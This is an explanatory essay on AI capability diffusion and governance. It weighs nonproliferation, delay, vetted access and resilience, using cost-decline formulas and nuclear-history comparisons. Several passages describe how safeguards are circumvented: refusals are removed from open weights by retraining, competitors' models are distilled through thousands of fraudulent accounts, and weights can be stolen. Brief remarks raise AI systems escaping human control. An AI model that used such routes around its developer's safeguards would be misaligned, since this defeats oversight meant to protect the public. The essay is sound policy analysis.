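# Can the spread of dual-use AI capabilities be controlled, and what should governance target instead?

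## What it means to control the spread of an AI capability

A dual-use capability can be used for both harmful purposes and protective or civilian ones. Finding flaws in software, for example, helps engineers repair them and attackers break in. AI systems now do this well. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether anyone can stop such capabilities from spreading and, if they can only delay it, what policy should aim at instead.

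The term "dual-use" is older than modern AI and has never had a single meaning. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) compares several definitions. The European Commission and the US export rules both describe goods with civil and military uses. The US National Academy of Sciences, writing about biology in 2004, contrasted use for human betterment with misuse for bioterrorism, and researchers in Maryland later widened the definition to include accidents. The debate about AI mostly follows the wider sense, because people fear use by criminals and terrorists as well as armies.

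AI is also a general-purpose technology, which economists define as one that finds uses across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the trades that adopt it. Electricity and the computer are the usual examples. The dangerous abilities of such a technology are seldom separate parts that a developer could leave out. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published when the AI company Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, reported that nobody had explicitly trained it to attack software. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which also made the model better at patching flaws. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts, it turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working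 attacks only twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. The balance between a capability's helpful and harmful uses can evidently shift from one model to the next without anyone intending it.

### Weights, and what a developer gives up by publishing them

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between these units are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones,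 and this is usually when they teach it to refuse harmful requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the finished weights can copy them like any other file.

A closed model is one that users reach only through an interface its developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. (Most open-weight models are not "open source" in the full sense, because their developers keep back the training data and code.)

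Suppose a company offers a model that finds software flaws, and sells access only through its own servers. It can notice a customer who points the model at a hospital's network and close that customer's account. It can also quickly give every user a better filter or, if that fails, withdraw the model. People in the field call such measures, together with trained refusals, safeguards. Once the company publishes the weights, it permanently loses these powers, as the UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The company can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users but not determined ones. The trained refusals remain in the published weights, but a user can often undo them with further training.

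Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. They also argue that the largest open-weight models still require a lot of computing power and skill, so misuse at the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given time) would come mainly from well-resourced actors. That barrier may be lower than it sounds. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a corporate network with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 at the developer's advertised prices, and the user would not need to own the hardware. A user who rents, though, again relies on a host who could monitor them.

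But open-weight models also have benefits that closed models cannot fully match. Some research into how models work internally needs direct access to the weights. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open-weight model. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own premises without sending data out, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one to their needs. Engineers who repair flaws can use one inside a private network, and no provider can alter or discontinue it. Open weights also spread the power to build and govern AI beyond a few firms and countries.

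How far these benefits outweigh the risk depends on the model. The framework by Tse and colleagues is a joint work of the Chinese governance group Concordia AI and Z.AI, a developer that publishes open-weight models. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk, but the cited passage concerns only models "not capable enough to be dangerous". In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered whether to restrict, monitor or actively promote open weights. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restriction at that time, but the models it considered were far weaker than today's.

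### How a capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more people and organisations, by any route. Publishing the weights is the most complete route because the recipient gets the model itself. In independent replication, another developer reaches the same level through its own research and training, without copying anything. This becomes cheaper over time, and the first developer cannot prevent it, however well it guards its model.

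A model's weights are stored as files, so they can be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025, but it cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would have the model without the developer's monitoring, and no reputation or customers to protect.

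Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the same abilities. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for a report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), and found one project in which researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers everywhere distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the practice is not illegal in itself. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese laboratories had drawn over 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.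 In September US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Z.AI, of similar campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Distillation happens, but how much it can achieve is less certain. It cannot reproduce the whole of a leading model or remove the need for computing power. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, preventing distillation would slow the spread of capabilities a good deal, but the effect would be much smaller if distillation is only one of several factors.

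Ordinary paid access gets less attention, perhaps because nothing leaves the developer's servers. Yet a customer who pays to use a model that finds software flaws has that capability for as long as the account lasts, and may need little skill to use it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to take over a remote machine, and had a complete, working attack by morning. Developers can refuse customers, but resellers give those customers access anyway. Anthropic described one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one the company banned.

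The last route is better scaffolding around a model that people already have. Scaffolding is software that lets a model plan, run programs and check its own results. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold that ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, set a separate copy of the model to work on each one, and passed every finding to another copy for checking. Anyone can improve a scaffold without changing the model's weights, so a developer who tests an open-weight model before release and finds it harmless has tested it only with the tools available at the time.

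Blocking one route causes only a limited delay, because there are several. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) treats each route as a random event with its own yearly rate and adds the rates together. The average wait until an actor holds an adequate substitute is one divided by the sum. Commey's starting values are assumptions, not measurements. They imply a combined rate of 0.95 a year for well-resourced attackers, or an average wait of about 1.05 years. If distillation accounted for half of that rate, stopping it would lengthen the wait to about 2.1 years. This probably overstates the delay, because adding the rates assumes that the routes are independent, and a laboratory that can no longer distil is likely to put more effort into the others.

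### Four things that "control" can mean

The most ambitious form of control is nonproliferation, a policy of indefinitely preventing more actors from obtaining a capability. For the flaw finder, it would mean that no criminal group ever obtains a tool as good as Mythos Preview. The argument for it rests on the size of the possible harm. If an AI system could help a small group cripple a power grid or release a pathogen, and if enough people would try, then a single success could be a catastrophe, and delay would only postpone it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts nearly all of these premises but rejects the conclusion. Toner thinks a serious attempt at permanent prevention would have to become more and more invasive as the capability became cheaper, and would fail anyway.

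Toner would accept delaying the spread of a capability. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, and AISI now measures it in months for cyber skills. Toner calls the useful part of such a delay the adaptation buffer, the period between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability, when society can build defences. On this view, a delay does very little good if nobody uses it to fix weaknesses. The aim is resilience, which is society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harmful use of a capability that is already widespread.

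The effect of withholding also depends on who has to wait. Commey assumes that well-resourced attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70. An actor's chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the rate. After one year of withholding, the chance is about 61% for these attackers and 50% for the defenders, so withholding has held back the defenders more. However, it stops almost all opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a free download but never steal or distil anything, because their rate is close to zero. Commey therefore draws no general verdict for or against release, and each of the four release policies in the model comes out best under some assumptions.

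Limiting access to vetted users lets them use a capability before others can. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, giving it first to a small group of organisations that secure important software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) describes the result as a window in which defenders could find and fix flaws. Under Commey's condition, such a window is worth something only if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Finding a flaw without patching it is not enough. Meanwhile, defenders outside the group have to wait, as attackers do.

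Control can also mean just knowing who has a capability, without trying to stop them. This aim can conflict with the others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the problem to places that are less visible and harder to govern. This has some merit, since buyers whom a company turns away go to resellers, where they get the same access without revealing their real names to the company. Publishing a model's weights limits visibility too, because anyone can examine the model but nobody can see who is using it on a private machine. The developer of a closed model can see its customers, but outsiders know only what the developer chooses to tell them about the model.

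Much of the disagreement over AI and misuse comes from mixing these meanings. When an open-weight model matches last year's best closed one, someone who hoped for permanent prevention will say control has failed, while someone who wanted seven months to patch hospital systems may say it worked. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want a delay of a year or two, or to be at least as worried about AI systems escaping human control as about misuse. Toner does not think adaptation is an adequate answer to loss of control. But listeners hear these advocates calling for indefinite restriction and surveillance, and respond to that.

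### Aiming at the frontier or at a fixed level

People also confuse two things a policy might try to control. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, whoever has it and however old the model, such as the skill to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. That skill is as dangerous in a two-year-old model on a home computer as in the newest model in a data centre. A frontier target is whatever systems are most advanced at the time, as when a government wants to know which companies could train a model better than any that now exists. The number of organisations able to reach the frontier stays small as it advances, while more and more people can reach any fixed level.

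A policy that limits who can reach the frontier can be useless for stopping the spread of a fixed level of capability. In Toner's example, export controls on chips cannot stop a person from running eight chips in a basement, but they may well limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier model requires. Fears about terrorists and criminals nearly always concern a fixed level. Some people reply that the frontier is still what counts, because defenders with the newest model can hold off attackers with an older one. Toner grants that this works to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of using the adaptation buffer well. A newer model can find a hospital's software flaws faster than an attacker's older one, but the hospital still has to install the fixes.

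Several kinds of evidence bear on whether any of these forms of control is possible. Cost theory can explain why a fixed level of ability becomes cheaper to reach, but it cannot predict when a particular group will reach it. The history of earlier dual-use technologies shows the conditions under which controls have lasted, although uranium cannot be copied the way a file can. Measurements of the lag provide dates, but only for the skills that the testers chose. The record of controls already in force shows what got past them, but not how much more would have spread without them. The withholding of Claude Mythos Preview provides a single case of what defenders did with an actual delay. The proposed alternatives need the same scrutiny: stronger defences, transparency, independent audits (examinations of a developer's systems and practices by a body that the developer does not control) and government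 access (a state's ability to test models, place evaluators with developers or see internal records). Whether claims of control make the public less watchful is a question about people's beliefs and habits, which evidence about models cannot settle.

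## Why a fixed capability becomes cheaper to reproduce

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make one of the fullest cases for nonproliferation. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They argue that a similar group with expert advice from an AI system could do much worse, especially with an engineered pathogen, because it multiplies after release. They also fear attacks on power grids and water systems, which they thought only states and highly skilled hackers could then carry out.

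They would limit a capability that helps attackers more than defenders and could cause a catastrophe, but let one that favours defenders spread widely. They put both of these threats in the first group. Cures take longer to develop than pathogens take to spread. Power and water companies often leave software unpatched for years, because their systems cannot stop running or because the supplier has gone out of business.

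They propose to keep such capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states in three ways. Compute security means tracking the advanced chips that train and run AI models. Sellers would need a licence naming each recipient, inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations, and chips could switch themselves off if someone moved them to the wrong country. Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. They aim only to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, because keeping out the best state hackers could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. They also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist. AI security means safeguards such as trained refusals and filters, backed by identity checks on customers, compulsory government tests and legal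 liability for developers.

Chips matter most in this plan. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat them like enriched uranium, and cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its performance on standard tests. But the compute needed for a given level of performance falls every year, and Toner bases the case against nonproliferation on this. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. If so, a government trying to keep a dangerous ability from terrorists would have to watch a few data centres at first, then every firm with a rack of chips, and eventually people's home computers. Each year it would intrude on more people and still miss more of them.

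In the April 2025 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and hope it will give policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. This is more modest than the indefinite restriction Toner takes them to want. If they want only temporary restriction, the dispute is about how long it can last and how much it is worth, which both depend on how quickly the cost of reproducing a capability falls.

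### Cheaper for followers and for leaders

Training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to two kinds of progress. Better hardware performs more computing operations per dollar, and better training methods, known as algorithmic progress, reach the same performance with fewer operations. In their notation, an investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and training with them produces a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). As hardware and methods improve, the same *i* gives a higher *p*.

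It follows that a developer can reach a fixed level of performance with less money each year, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer who keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. They took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe applied them to the amount of data that training requires.

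Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can afford to train such a model. Then the largest investor can, and it learns of the danger before anyone else. Later a medium-sized company can afford to train one too, and eventually so can an individual. By then the largest investor has moved on to abilities that the others cannot yet reach. It can therefore stay ahead indefinitely, even though others eventually gain each ability.

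This simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, but the leaders have spent more and more. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Higher spending widens the leaders' advantage, but it doesn't stop followers from reaching old levels. A performance ceiling can narrow the advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that a better program was hardly more useful. If a dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, followers will eventually match the leaders at it.

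### How long a follower waits

A short formula turns the access effect into a waiting time. Let *C* be what the first developer paid to reach a capability, *B* what a follower can spend, and *r* the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*r*ᵗ. The follower can afford it when this equals *B*, so the wait is

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*) years.

The following figures are illustrative. They assume that the first developer paid $200 million.

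| Yearly fall in cost (*r*) | Wait with $100 million | Wait with $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.5 years | 9.8 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 2 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 1.1 years |

Because the formula contains logarithms, the poorer group waits less than seven times as long as the richer follower, even though it has only a fiftieth of the money.

The formula also lets us compare controls. If *r* is 3, chip controls that double a follower's computing costs would add a one-time delay of 7.6 months, whatever the follower's budget. Slowing the fall in cost would delay the poorest groups longer. If *r* dropped from 3 to 2, the $2 million group would wait 6.6 years instead of 4.2. But lowering *r* would mean slowing research on training methods all over the world.

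### How fast the cost is falling

Researchers cannot observe *r* directly, so they infer it from the scores and training compute of existing models, and their results differ widely. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It adds that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

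Several estimates suggest that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares an Epoch finding that the compute needed halves about every eight months, a guess of about 4 a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about 3 that other researchers derived from the falling prices of open models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of tasks that models can complete. It calculates how much compute growth would explain the increase in task length, subtracts the actual growth, and attributes the rest to better methods, which gives 3.5 a year. That figure includes gains from post-training, but the assumed link between compute and task length comes from only two model families.

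These figures don't account for hardware getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the hardware gain at a factor of about 1.3 a year. Multiplying this by an *r* of 3 for training methods gives 3.9, which shortens the $2 million group's wait from 4.2 years to 3.4.

Comparisons of individual models tend to give higher values. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 per year, with a median of around 10, but described the method as "quite unreliable". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers favour international limits on AI development. It looked only at models that had used less compute than any earlier model to reach a given score, and its figure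 of 60 depends on weights that its author chose subjectively. One LessWrong commenter thought 60 too high but also thought 3 too low for followers, because figures based on pre-training alone leave out distillation and post-training.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate, a factor of only about 1.6 a year when the training data and model size stay the same. Better data may explain most of the gap between this and higher estimates, since Epoch AI suspects that it accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, 1.6 is too low for a follower who can get that data or generate it by distilling a stronger model, though it may be about right for one who can't.

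A single value of *r* may also be wrong for small groups. Researchers at MIT FutureTech report in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency came from methods that work better the more compute a developer uses. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that while everybody is scaling up, the growing gains from one such method can look like a steady flow of new discoveries. A group with $2 million would get much less out of the method than a company with $100 million. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were doing large training runs. If they faced a long shortage of compute, they might get better at small ones, so a chip restriction could encourage the research that helps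 small groups most.

For a well-funded company, a value between 3 and 10 seems reasonable, which means a wait of several months. For a small group training its own model, the evidence is consistent with a wait of about two to nearly ten years.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes a follower who trains a model alone, from scratch. But a terrorist group doesn't have to train anything if someone else publishes the weights. Its wait then depends on the first well-funded developer willing to publish, and its own budget hardly matters. In the illustration, the wait falls from 4.2 years to 7.6 months plus however long that developer takes to decide to publish. Theft could shorten it further. Distillation and published research lower the cost for anyone who trains a model.

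Existing models can also improve after release. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls such improvements "non-model gains" and describes three kinds. Inference gain comes from giving a model more computing time for each answer. With one such technique, a small open-weight model from the Qwen family matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Systems gain comes from scaffolding and other tools. Once someone publishes how to build a good scaffold, anyone can use it. Asset gain comes from things that few people have, such as secret data on software flaws or pathogens, so it matters mainly for governments. Earlier research cited in the paper found cases in which specialised data improved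 a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

Goemans and colleagues argue that more people can reach a dangerous level because the models anyone can obtain are improving too, even if the best results still need the best models. They accept that the underlying model limits what a scaffold can do. A critic could add that a scaffold cannot do much for a weak model, and that the most impressive demonstrations have used models at or near the frontier. Even so, adding a scaffold to an available model can shorten a follower's wait without a new training run for a government to notice.

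The formula also omits some factors that slow followers down. Training a large model takes skilled engineers as well as money, and leading companies have become secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and methods behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that new methods now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and staff who change employers. A follower who has to rediscover these methods will take longer than the formula predicts.

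### The adaptation buffer and how to use it

If a fixed capability will spread anyway, the time before it spreads becomes valuable. Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer and sees two ways to lengthen it. One is to delay its end. Developers already keep new frontier models private, and comparable open models appear months or years later. Toner approves of this practice and is willing to call it limited nonproliferation. The other way is to start the buffer earlier by forecasting which dangerous abilities are about to appear. AI companies already run trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were nearly able to do so.

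Better forecasting gives defenders more time without requiring anyone to restrict access, whatever the value of *r*. If testers foresee an ability six months before it arrives, defenders gain six months to prepare. In the illustration, that would nearly double the buffer for the richer follower.

Besides defensive AI, Toner suggests using the time to train the operators of power and water systems, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and prepare vaccine factories that can expand quickly. Toner claims no expertise in either field and offers these suggestions only as a sketch.

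*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a more systematic way to look for such measures. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI models act on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three.

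Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing personal emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can *avoid* some attacks by making employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the threat of prosecution may deter others. It can *defend* against the emails that arrive by training staff, flagging suspicious messages, and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in, there are ways to *remedy* the damage. An arms manufacturer, for instance, might keep false documents among the real ones so that a foreign buyer could not trust the stolen files. For an attack on a power grid, remedies would include spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

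A restriction on a model usually affects good uses along with bad ones. A model without virology knowledge is useless to students and vaccine researchers as well as bioterrorists. Measures against phishing don't restrict good uses, and they also work against criminals who use no AI or use a model unknown to governments. Bernardi and colleagues still regard such adaptation as a complement to restrictions. They compare it with climate policy, in which governments try to cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

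### Resilience and the cost of extraordinary measures

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, would rely more on resilience. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a serious nonproliferation policy would require extraordinary state intervention. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that are predicted but not yet observed, or if it restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. The same is true if it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through emergency powers. They don't rule out such measures, but they demand a stronger justification the more of these features a measure has.

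Kapoor and Narayanan expect nonproliferation to require more and more restrictions. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then paid access to closed ones, and it would need a licensing system to decide which models companies may release. The next powerful digital technology would require the same controls again. They also consider nonproliferation brittle, because a single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could make it fail all at once. The *r* in the formula would jump for a year, and a country that had relied on a long delay before the capability spread would have few other defences. They do not object in this way to milder steps. They call chip export controls a modest intervention and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

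Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence that resilience can work comes from computer security. For years, automatic tools have found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Although anyone could download these tools, defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. The analogy is helpful but limited, because a fuzzer only finds flaws, whereas Mythos Preview could also turn them into working attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the early internet went through a period when teenagers could bring down major websites, and they expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

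They acknowledge that the weakest point in their case is that resilience requires legislators, agencies, companies and local services to act together. The US federal government has done little of this so far, even where both camps agree on what it should do. Giving an order to a handful of AI companies is much simpler. So the choice may be between a restriction that a government can impose quickly and defences that it should build but might not.

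### Whether defence can keep up

The performance effect gives some hope that defenders with newer models can hold off attackers with older ones. According to Pilz and colleagues, leaders could also run many more copies of a model than a small group could, which would help even near a performance ceiling. But they say the leaders' advantage is large against an individual and much smaller against a state or a rich company, and that defensive systems may need permission to enter sensitive networks or read private messages. Most importantly, they say, the field must not favour attackers too heavily. For example, a very good protein model might still fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model had designed. In biology, screening DNA orders or stockpiling masks may therefore do more good than a superior model.

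The strongest reason for nonproliferation is that a single successful attack might kill thousands or millions of people. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 groups have a dangerous capability, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the groups act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 63%. Keeping the capability from 900 of them would cut the chance to about 10%. So would a defence that made each group ten times less likely to succeed. But as costs fall, more groups obtain the capability and the restriction loses its effect, while the defence also works against the new groups, at least until attackers find a way round it.

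Neither approach eliminates the risk, and there may be no adequate remedy once a contagious pathogen is spreading. Restriction is therefore easier to justify for the few capabilities that favour attackers and could kill very large numbers of people. Pilz and colleagues, whose work supplies much of the theory behind Toner's argument, accept that governments may have to limit the spread of such capabilities. This reasoning supports the ban that Hendrycks and colleagues want on publishing expert-level virology models better than it supports their general comparison of chips with uranium.

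Adaptation may also be too slow. Hendrycks and colleagues note that software in critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years, sometimes decades, while a well-funded follower in the illustration needs less than eight months to reproduce the capability. Toner concedes much of this. As the work on non-model gains suggests, a new technique might suddenly make models that are already widespread far better at hacking, leaving almost no time to adapt. Toner would not be optimistic if several threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil. Slow adaptation is a reason to start early and to delay the spread of capabilities where that is easy, but it doesn't make permanent restriction more feasible.

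### Restraint while few can train the best models

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is about a frontier target. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, wants governments to remain able to stop the development of more advanced AI if they decide it is too dangerous. In the plan he considers, states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and let rival states verify compliance. People could keep using existing models. The plan may still be feasible because a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and most of those chips are in a fairly small number of large data centres.

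The plan has to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model in the first place. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. No state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore treats creating such a model as almost irreversible.

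Falling compute requirements also threaten this plan, but later. If the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, a limit that covers training runs on 10,000 chips today would have to cover runs on about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. At a factor of 10, it would have to cover runs on a single chip after four years. (These figures assume the same training time and type of chip.) A frontier target gradually becomes a fixed-capability target, with all the problems that Toner describes. Barnett, who gives a range of 3 to 60 for the yearly fall, concludes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on AI research itself. States might have to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

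That would be an extraordinary intervention by any of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, and Barnett does not ask for it now. For now he proposes to track chips, develop ways to monitor them, keep their production concentrated, require companies to report on dangerous capabilities, and begin talks between the United States and China. He favours acting early because nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips, or how much algorithmic progress, would be too much. But the same uncertainty could justify almost any precaution at almost any time.

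Toner's argument applies only to misuse, so it is compatible with this kind of policy. Besides chip controls, Toner thinks the chip features that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes might help verify agreements between the United States and China. Societies have long experience of adapting when new technology gives dangerous people more powerful tools. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if machines more capable than people escaped control, because societies have never dealt with such machines. Pilz and colleagues add that a model its developer cannot control would be hard to use for defence. Even if careful companies declined to build one, falling costs would let a growing number of others try.

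## What earlier dual-use technologies show

Governments have tried to control dual-use technologies before, with very different results. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, more than eighty years after the first test. Strong encryption, which the United States used to list as a munition, now comes with ordinary smartphones.

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed that two properties of a technology explain much of the difference, at least for arms control between states. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that merchant ships lack, but a military drone may look just like a commercial one. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Both use aircraft for many purposes but nuclear technology for only a few, mostly at separate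 sites.

A state that signs an arms agreement needs some way to check that its rival complies. Spies and satellites can usually do this from outside if the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one. Otherwise, inspectors have to go in. A country can accept inspections when the technology has few uses, because someone who inspects a uranium plant learns little about the country's tanks or car industry. But someone who inspects drone factories may learn a lot about other weapons and trade secrets. When a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than states will accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

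| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: treaties limited them, at first without inspections | Warships, aircraft, tanks: states relied on their own intelligence or on tightly limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

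To test the idea, they listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed over time, so there were 29 cases in all. They rated each case on both properties and read the records of negotiations to see what had hindered agreement.

The most persuasive cases are those that changed over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

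Attempts to control anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and three rounds of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1978 to 1989 produced no agreement. Bad relations cannot fully explain this, because the two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while the satellite talks were making no progress.

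The study has limits that matter for AI. It covers agreements between states, so it doesn't show whether a technology will reach criminals. Vaynman and Volpe also left out components such as microprocessors and supporting technologies such as cryptography, partly because states have had little to gain from limiting them. The 29 cases therefore include neither AI chips nor encryption.

### Nuclear weapons

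In March 1963, when the world had four nuclear powers, US President John F. Kennedy warned in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that there might be 10 by 1970, and possibly 15, 20 or 25 during the 1970s. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

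In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear weapons, recounts that Kennedy's warning drew on a secret study that named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built it, and South Africa then dismantled its six warheads. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built one.

Secrecy did little to contain the knowledge of how to build an atomic bomb. In 1949, US intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have one by mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came only months after the forecast was made. A bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, however, and these come from large, expensive plants. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that it is relatively easy to notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders.

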